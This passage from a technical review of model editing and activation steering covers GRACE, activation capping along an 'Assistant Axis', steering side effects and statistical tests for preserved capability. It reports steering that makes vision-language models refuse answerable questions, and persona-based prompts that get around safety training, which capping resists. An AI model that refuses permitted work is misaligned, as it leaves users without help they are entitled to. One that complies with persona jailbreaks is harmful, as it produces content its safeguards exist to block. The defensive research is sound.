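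The correction also depended heavily on steering the prompt's tokens. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the generated tokens, honesty under StTP fell from 77 to 42. The gate added no measurable time per token, so conditional steering does not inherently require the extra computation of a judge model, which LLM-CAS runs for free-form answers.

### Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

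Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, apply a threshold to a model's persona. Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant, but long emotional or philosophical conversations can draw them into other characters, which are more likely to give harmful answers. The Assistant Axis is the difference between a model's average activation when it answers normally and its average when it plays other characters. Activation capping keeps the projection on this axis from falling below a value $\tau$:

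$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h^{\top}v - \tau,\; 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5, a projection of 3 rises to 5 and one of 8 does not change. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum. It is the same operation as StMP with $\alpha = 0.5$, and MERA's rule has the same form but uses a different direction. Each method moves the activation only as far as the threshold.

Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of projections across 912,000 responses, in many of which the model was playing a character. This is close to the average for the model's normal answers, so the cap probably acts on a large share of ordinary text. If so, $f$ in the gate formula is high, and the method can preserve capability only by keeping $d$ small. The push is small for normal text, which lies close to the threshold, and large for responses far from the model's usual persona.

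Capping was applied at every token across 8 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. It reduced harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get around safety training by nearly 60%. Scores did not fall overall on IFEval (following instructions), MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GSM8K (school mathematics) or EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). This evidence is broader than in most steering papers and includes tasks that require more than a single-letter answer.

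However, Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and chose the best using these same capability scores and harmful prompts, so its results are probably slightly better than they would be on new questions. The benchmarks also omit the legitimate work most likely to trigger the cap. Requests to write in a particular character's voice pushed the models away from the assistant persona, so capping could make their fiction worse without affecting any of the four scores.

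### Remembering the errors already found

If someone has already reported an error, the gate doesn't need to judge whether an answer is wrong. It only has to recognize the question. GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, introduced, works this way. When the model makes a mistake, GRACE stores three things for one chosen layer:

- a key, which is the activation that enters the layer on that input;
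- a value, which is a replacement for the layer's output, found by gradient descent so that the model gives the right answer;
- a radius, which sets how close a later input must come to count as a match.

For each new input, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the input lies within that key's radius, the key's stored value replaces the layer's output; otherwise, the layer runs as usual. In GPT-style models, GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt. When a new error falls close to an old one that needs the same answer, GRACE enlarges the old key's radius to cover both. If the answers differ, it gives each error its own key and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

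This protects other inputs almost by construction, because the model processes any input outside every radius exactly as it originally did, however many corrections the system has stored. The table shows the results after long runs of edits. The first two tasks use scores from 0 to 1 (higher is better), and the third uses perplexity (lower is better).

| Task and model | Original test, before | Original test, after | Corrected inputs, after | Edits | Keys |
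|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE questions, T5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1,000 | 137 |
| Court documents, BERT | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 381 | 252 |
| False biographies, GPT-2 XL | 15.98 | 15.84 | 7.14 | 1,392 | 1,341 |

On the biographies, ROME ended with perplexities of 30 on the original test and 104 on the corrected sentences, but these results predate the first report of the fault in its code. GRACE's protection fails on the court documents, where the model had to sort US Supreme Court cases by topic. The edits dealt with cases from later decades, when the categories had changed. Old and new cases probably have similar activations, so the radii around corrected cases also captured old ones that the model had classified correctly. All three models are small by current standards, and the original tests don't measure reasoning or coding.

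The radius that protects other inputs also limits how well a correction carries over to rephrasings. Suppose a corrected question has its key at $(2, 1)$, a rephrasing has its key at $(2.6, 1.8)$, which is 1.0 away, and an unrelated question has its key at $(2.9, 1)$, which is 0.9 away. Any radius large enough to include the rephrasing also includes the unrelated question. Cases like this are hard to avoid because distances between activations reflect wording and sentence form as well as meaning.

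Hartvigsen and colleagues observed the trade-off over 3,000 edits to T5. A small starting radius of 0.1 preserved the original test scores best, while a radius of 3.0 generalized better to unseen rephrasings. Middle layers did well on both measures, but corrections made at a late layer did not generalize at small radii. They concluded that GRACE can generalize, but *MindBridge* (2025) reports that GRACE's generalization collapses under extensive editing. It cites *WISE* (2024), which argues that lifelong editing methods can hardly achieve reliability, generalization and locality all at once.

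Permanent weight edits can also fail when a prompt is reworded. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) edited several facts about the same subject, then tested them with questions phrased as user instructions. With MEMIT-Merge, a version of MEMIT for edits that share a subject, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer 76% of the time, but only 53% when the question was also paraphrased. Changing the form of the prompt shifted the edited layer's output by 26.1 on average, while a shift of about 23.3 was enough to lose the new answer. A weight edit therefore has a radius too, but the model and the editing formula determine it, whereas an engineer can set GRACE's radius directly.

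Liu and colleagues also found that activations at the subject's last token hardly depend on how the prompt is worded. Their cosine similarity was about 0.9 across wordings of the same fact and about 0.04 between different subjects. A gate that used this token instead of the prompt's last token would probably recognize rephrasings better, but it would also fire on every other question about the same subject.

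Even a perfect match corrects only the answer to the stored question. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of changing a model's answer about the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID. The model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic does not change, although it should now be swine flu.

### Missed errors and needless interventions

Every gate can make two mistakes: it can stay closed on an error or fire on a right answer. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong without the intervention, $t$ the share of those errors on which the gate fires, and $c$ the share of the flagged errors that the intervention fixes. If $f$ is now the share of right answers on which the gate fires, and $d$ the share of those that the intervention spoils, accuracy changes by

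$$e\,t\,c - (1-e)\,f\,d$$

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, the gate catches 60% of them, and the intervention fixes half of those, for a gain of 3 points. If the gate also fires on 5% of right answers and the intervention makes a fifth of those wrong, the loss is 0.9 points. A more sensitive gate might catch 90% of errors but fire on 30% of right answers. The gain would then be 4.5 points and the loss 5.4, so intervening would lower overall accuracy.

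The balance between gain and loss also depends on how often the model is wrong. At an error rate of 1%, the original gate's gain shrinks to 0.3 points and its loss rises to about 1 point. A gate tuned on a benchmark where the model is often wrong can therefore do more harm than good in ordinary use, where the model may be right far more often.

Steering a model to decline questions raises the same problem. *Dr. No* (2026) steers vision-language models to decline questions they can't answer. In one test, steering raised the score for declining unanswerable questions from 68 to 91 but lowered the score on answerable ones from 76 to 44. An optional gate can reduce such needless refusals.

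For errors that nobody has reported, the gate has to detect a false answer without access to the true one, and no method does this reliably. Many gates look for signs of uncertainty, but models also make confident errors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 4,000 factual questions. The models answered only 11% to 21% correctly and declined to answer most of the rest. A probe for questions the model couldn't answer flagged uncertain errors 21 to 32 percentage points more often than confident ones. It separated the two kinds of error no better than a simple measure of how spread out the model's probabilities were for the first token of the answer.

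Confident errors were also harder to change. Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline to answer in 18% to 44% more of the cases where they had made an uncertain error, but in only 2% to 5% more of the cases where they had made a confident error. Even when steering worked, it replaced a false answer with no answer, so a system that aims to supply the right answer, such as LLM-CAS, would still have to find it.

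## What tests would show that general capability is preserved

Most experiments on editing and steering measure general capability with MMLU, GLUE (a collection of short language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing), or both. A model that has lost considerable ability can still do well on these tests because they require very little output. Many studies also use so few questions that they would probably miss a loss of several points.

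### What short answers miss

Liu and colleagues tested their GEDIT editor on MMLU by comparing the probabilities the edited model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and on sentiment analysis by comparing those it gave to the words "positive" and "negative". Neither test required the model to write anything, so in principle a model could get a perfect score on both and still be unable to finish a paragraph.

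Long tasks are harder on a damaged model because errors compound. Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability $e$, independently, and can't recover from a mistake. It then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

If a single error fails the task, a model with an error rate of 1% per step completes 37% of 100-step tasks, and one with a rate of 1.5% completes 22%. On a test of single steps, accuracy would fall only from 99% to 98.5%, and detecting that reliably would take about 6,100 questions for each model. About 120 of the long tasks would be enough to detect the same damage, though they add up to 12,000 steps, so the long test doesn't save computation. Real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which reduces the effect, but an intervention could weaken that ability too.

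Conversations can also reveal damage that single answers don't show. Herbster and colleagues had a steered model talk with an unsteered copy of itself that played the user, for five turns in the honesty tests and ten in the compassion tests. They counted how often the steered model reused sentences from earlier turns. Even unsteered models repeat themselves more as a conversation goes on, but the fixed vector added the most repetition, and under compassion steering its text became less coherent over the ten turns. They had picked settings at which single answers stayed at least 90% as coherent as those of the well-instructed, unsteered model, so a test of single answers would have missed this decline.

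### Nine things to measure

No single benchmark covers general capability. The table lists nine measures, with a typical test for each and the kind of damage it can detect.

| Measure | Typical test | Damage it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | Lost or altered facts |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, with full working | Mistakes that carry over from one step to the next |
| Code | HumanEval, which runs the programs a model writes | Small slips in long, exact output |
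| Instruction following | IFEval | Ignored limits on length, format or content |
| Long context | Questions about a detail deep inside a long document | Failure to find or use distant text |
| Multi-step tool use | Tasks that need a series of searches, commands or file changes | Compounding errors and failure to recover from them |
| Calibration | The model's confidence compared with its accuracy | Overconfidence, even where accuracy is unchanged |
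| Fluency | Perplexity, repetition and ratings of free text | Incoherent, repetitive or cut-off writing |
| Divergence from the unmodified model | Next-token probabilities on the same text | Changes on inputs that no benchmark covers |

Calibration is easy to overlook because it can get worse while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model gets 80% of MMLU questions right and gives its chosen answers an average probability of 0.8. If steering raises that average to 0.95 but the score stays at 80%, the model's confidence becomes misleading to users and unreliable for any gate that uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to intervene.

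Existing test suites cover parts of this list. The RLSEdit experiments by Wang and colleagues included mathematics and code, and the study of activation capping included instruction following. Long context and tool use are mostly missing from research on editing and steering, although current models are often used for long tasks with tools.

The usual benchmarks don't measure some losses. *CapTrack* (2026) tests models for forgetting after further training and reports changes in competence, behaviour and execution separately. After instruction fine-tuning, the models' answers covered less of what the questions required, with a drop of about 1% for Qwen models, 14% for Llama and 19% for Gemma. The models' understanding of supplied text hardly suffered. Behaviour changed most in style and in how much the models elaborated. These results concern fine-tuning, but a study of steering found a similar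 pattern.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They listed 67 behaviours, such as showing initiative, giving examples, disclosing uncertainty and detecting harmful intent. For Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, they made each steering vector from the difference in average activations between prompts that encouraged a behaviour and prompts that discouraged it. In each model, between 47 and 52 vectors reliably changed their target behaviour.

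Ong and colleagues added each vector at one middle layer, at every token of the prompt and the answer. They used five strengths, some suppressing the behaviour and some amplifying it, and kept the range narrow enough that the text stayed coherent. For each vector, the model answered 96 prompts four times at each strength, which came to about 128,000 answers per model. A separate judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

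For each pair, they fitted a straight line to the scores and calculated

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the average change in behaviour $j$ per unit of strength when behaviour $i$ is steered, and $w_i$ is the width of the range of strengths. If the score rises by 2 points per unit and the range is 0.12 wide, the side effect is 0.24 points.

Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the tested pairs were coupled, meaning that the side effect remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. On average, steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest on Gemma-3-4B was 1.09. These effect sizes cover the whole range from suppression to amplification, so going from no steering to full strength would have about half the effect. The study could not reliably detect changes below about 0.1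 points, so it may have missed many of them.

As a control, Ong and colleagues steered along random directions, and scores moved by only about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The control was small, but it suggests that the side effects depend on what a direction represents, not just on the size of the disturbance. Wolf and colleagues' theory models the effect of steering on unrelated questions as random noise, which may be accurate enough for trivia questions but doesn't fit these results.

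One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Vectors that made a model show more initiative also tended to make it give more examples, explain more, and write fewer short, punchy answers. Other vectors did the reverse. Answer length explained at most 19% of the measured effects, so the judge's scores did not simply reflect length.

Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, is a poor predictor of side effects. It explained at most 19% of the variation in coupling between held-out pairs, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. This is partly because similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects often aren't. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects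 both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal either.

Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a vector's effect travels through the later layers. Among the side effects their method ranked as largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Developers could use these predictions to choose which behaviours to test first, but the predictions are wrong too often to replace the tests.

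All the study's scores come from a judge model. When one author rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the author's and the judge's rankings met a preset standard for agreement on only four, though a second judge model agreed closely with the first. The experiments also concern always-on vectors for conduct and style, so they don't show how a gated factual correction would behave.

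### Why accuracy can stay the same

Ong and colleagues did not measure task accuracy, and many of the changes they found could leave it unchanged. A vector that makes answers terser can't shorten a one-letter answer, and a multiple-choice answer changes only when another option overtakes the leading one. Suppose a model gives options A to D scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1. If steering changes the first two scores to 3.5 and 2.5, the probability of A falls from 0.81 to 0.65, but the model still answers A. Terseness might do real harm in mathematics, however, where leaving out the working can lead to mistakes.

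Accuracy can also stay level because gains and losses cancel. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared models with compressed versions of themselves, which store each weight less precisely. Accuracy hardly changed, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right. Users who relied on the lost answers are worse off even if the model gains others.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts answers that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. It treats the first kind as forgetting and corrects the count for chance, because guessing can otherwise look like forgetting. Suppose a model reliably answers 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and guesses the other 400, getting 100 of those right. If an intervention changes only the guesses, about 75 of the correct guesses become wrong and about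 75 of the wrong ones become right, so 15% of the answers flip even though the model has forgotten nothing.

Divergence measures compare the next-token probabilities of the original and modified models on the same text, so they can detect changes that don't alter the model's answer. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the example with options A to D, total variation is 0.16 and KL divergence is 0.07.

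Total variation seems easier to interpret than KL divergence. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models and counted how often the most likely next token changed. The rate was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, so an average of 0.05 would mean that about one token choice in 20 had changed. KL divergence is harder to convert this way because the number of changed tokens grows roughly with its square root, at a rate that varied fourfold between models and kinds of text. In comparisons of compressed models across different models and texts, KL divergence was smaller for the one with more changed tokens in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

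Felicio found that compression disturbs the choice between likely tokens much as random noise does. A steering vector instead pushes in a chosen direction, so the ratio is worth checking under steering too. A changed token may also be a harmless synonym.

Divergence has predicted forgetting in some experiments but not in others. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its original, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much the model forgot. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found the same relationship with a training method that tries random changes to the weights, but not with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another,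 though with only six data points for each combination of model and task. Low divergence is therefore encouraging, but researchers still need to test capability directly.

### Showing that little was lost

Papers often report that an intervention caused no significant drop in a benchmark score. This means only that the test didn't detect a drop, and a small test may be unlikely to detect one. *Painless Activation Steering* sensibly defines catastrophic forgetting as a loss greater than an acceptable threshold. But it bases its conclusion that most of its vectors avoid such forgetting on negligible average changes and the absence of a significant drop.

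*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the new model is worse than the old one by at least some margin. The new model passes only if the data are inconsistent with a loss that large. A small or noisy test therefore makes it harder to claim that capability is preserved, whereas it would make that claim easier in an ordinary test for a difference.

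Let $\varepsilon$ be the margin. Give each question a value $d$ of +1 if the intervention turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. If $\bar d$ is the average over $n$ questions and $s$ is the standard deviation, the modified model passes at the one-sided 5% level when

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} > -\varepsilon$$

This calculation is paired, because it compares two answers to the same question. Suppose a share $q$ of the answers flip, half in each direction. Then $s^2 = q$, and the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

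$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,q}{\varepsilon^2}$$

If 6% of answers flip with no net change, ruling out a loss of one point takes about 3,700 questions.

An unpaired comparison, which gives each model its own set of questions, needs far more questions. At 70% accuracy, $q$ in the formula becomes $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$, and each model has to answer about 26,000 questions. Pairing helps because both models get the same mark on most questions, and those questions add no noise. Researchers only need to keep the individual answers to make a paired comparison, but readers often can't make one because many papers publish only average scores.

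*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this kind of calculation before running a test. If the number of questions is fixed, the formula gives the smallest loss the test can rule out. The table shows this loss in percentage points for several test sizes and flip rates, again assuming no true loss and aiming for an 80% chance of passing.

| Questions | 2% of answers flip | 6% flip | 15% flip |
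|---|---|---|---|
| 164 (HumanEval) | 2.7 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 3,700 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 14,042 (MMLU) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The standard benchmarks for code are thus too small to rule out even moderate losses, and researchers would have to combine several of them. The top row is only approximate, because with 164 questions and a flip rate of 2%, about three answers would change, which is too few for the formula to be accurate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions, including in paired comparisons, and recommends Bayesian intervals.

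Liu and colleagues conclude that GEDIT edits models without catastrophic forgetting, but the GEDIT paper used only 200 MMLU questions. Llama3-8B's score rose by two points over the first 1,000 edits and then fell, ending four points below where it started. Four points is roughly eight questions, since the paper reports an F1 score rather than accuracy. If 12 answers (6%) flipped, ten from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, the 95% interval for the true loss runs from about 0.7 to 7.4 points. If 40 flipped, 24 for the worse and 16 for the better, the interval runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 10. GEDIT clearly avoided the collapse seen with the methods it was compared against, but the test is too small to show that the model's knowledge was intact.

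Researchers should set the margin before they see the results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) bases its margin on the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and uses two points for all its accuracy comparisons. By contrast, *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a margin of three points on 542 programming tasks and states that it chose the margin after seeing the data. After a correction for testing several model sizes, two of the sizes had p-values of 0.051, just above the 5% threshold. With results that close, a slightly different margin could change the conclusion.

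The right margin depends on the task. If accuracy on single steps falls by one point, from 99% to 98%, success on a 100-step task drops from 37% to 13%. Passing a short test with a one-point margin is therefore weak evidence that performance on long tasks is preserved, so long tasks need their own tests and margins.

Running many tests can require more questions. If researchers try ten methods and announce whichever ones pass, some may pass by luck. A stricter threshold of 0.5% for each method guards against this but raises the number of questions needed from 3,700 to about 7,000. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about leaderboards, which compare many pairs of models at once.

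If one method has to pass on every measure, the threshold can stay at 5%, because a single failure is enough to reject the claim. But even a harmless method may then fail at least one test. With eight independent tests and an 80% chance of passing each, it would pass them all only 17% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all eight to 80% takes about 7,600 questions per test.

Testing on many questions also can't make up for testing only one modified model. The confidence interval then applies only to that model, and another set of corrections, or the same set in a different order, might do more damage. Liu and colleagues averaged their main editing results over three orders. A test of general capability should also average over several orders, as well as over different sets of corrections.

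### An experiment that would decide the question

A decisive experiment would use several methods to make the same corrections to the same model, and compare how much general capability the model loses with each. The table lists the six versions, or arms, it would need.

| Arm | How it corrects the model | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | No correction | The baseline for every other arm |
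| Prompted | Finds stored facts that match the question and adds them to the prompt | The cost of correcting through the input alone |
| Weight edit | A current editor, tuned for the model | The cost of a permanent change |
| LoRA | A trained adapter that stays on | The cost of ordinary fine-tuning that can be removed |
| Always-on intervention | A change to activations at every token | Active loss without a gate |
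| Gated intervention | A change to activations only on selected inputs, including LLM-CAS | How much loss selective use avoids |

A seventh arm would put the LoRA adapter behind the same gate as the activation-level intervention. If the two gated arms preserve general capability equally well, the protection comes from the gate, and changing activations instead of weights adds nothing to it.

Researchers would have to compare the methods at settings where they correct errors equally well. Otherwise, the method that changes the model least will look safest. They could, for example, require each corrected model to answer 80% of held-out rephrasings correctly, and use the weakest settings that reach this target. Testing on the original questions would work poorly, because a method that only memorizes those answers would pass. A method that can't reach the target has failed as a correction, whatever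 its effect on general capability. Researchers should also plot capability against correction success for each method, since the ranking may change at a different target.

Researchers would choose all settings, including layers, strengths and gate thresholds, using data separate from the final capability questions and the rephrasings in the final comparison. LLM-CAS would have to answer without access to the answer key, as it would in real use.

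Each arm would go through the nine measures at three points:

- With the intervention on, using questions close to the corrected ones. A gate is likely to fire here, so any active loss should be easiest to see.
- On unrelated inputs, with the system running as it would in real use. For gated arms, researchers would record how often the gate fires, then force it to fire on a sample of the same inputs. This would show whether the system is safe because the intervention does little harm or because it rarely acts.
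- After removal. Outputs from the activation-level and LoRA arms should match the unmodified model's exactly in new conversations, apart from small numerical differences. For weight edits, restoring a saved copy of the weights should have the same result, so the useful test is to remove one correction and keep the rest.

The experiment would also need runs with 1, 100 and 10,000 corrections. A single correction shows the immediate effect on general capability, but researchers would have to repeat the test with many different facts, because some early editors broke a model when correcting a few facts and were harmless on the others. At 100 corrections, the older editors had begun to fail, and several steering vectors would already interfere with one another. At 10,000, even some recent editors have collapsed. Some runs should apply the corrections one at a time and others in batches. For LLM-CAS,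 researchers would train the agent on successive groups of errors and retest it on the oldest, to find out whether the agent itself forgets how to correct them.

Two more controls would help explain the results. Applying random perturbations of the same size as the real interventions would show how much harm comes from disturbance alone. Using models that score well above chance on every test would avoid the problem with GPT-J, whose MMLU score was already too low to fall much.

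Such an experiment would be large but feasible. Testing five modified arms at three scales, with 3,700 questions on each of eight measures, would require 444,000 answers for one set of corrections. That is about three and a half times as many as Ong and colleagues generated for each of their models. Repeating the tests with more sets of corrections, adding the gated LoRA arm and asking the extra questions needed to pass every test would make the total several times larger. Measuring divergence adds little computation, because it requires only the next-token probabilities on fixed text.

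The case for temporary correction would be strong if the gated intervention passed every non-inferiority test at 10,000 corrections, while a well-tuned weight edit with the same success rate showed losses clearly larger than the margin on some of them. If both passed, researchers would have no reason based on general capability to prefer either, and could choose by cost or ease of removal. If the gated intervention passed only because its gate rarely fired, the result would hold only for users whose questions seldom trigger it. If a test's interval included both zero and a loss larger than the margin, that test would be inconclusive, and researchers would need more questions.
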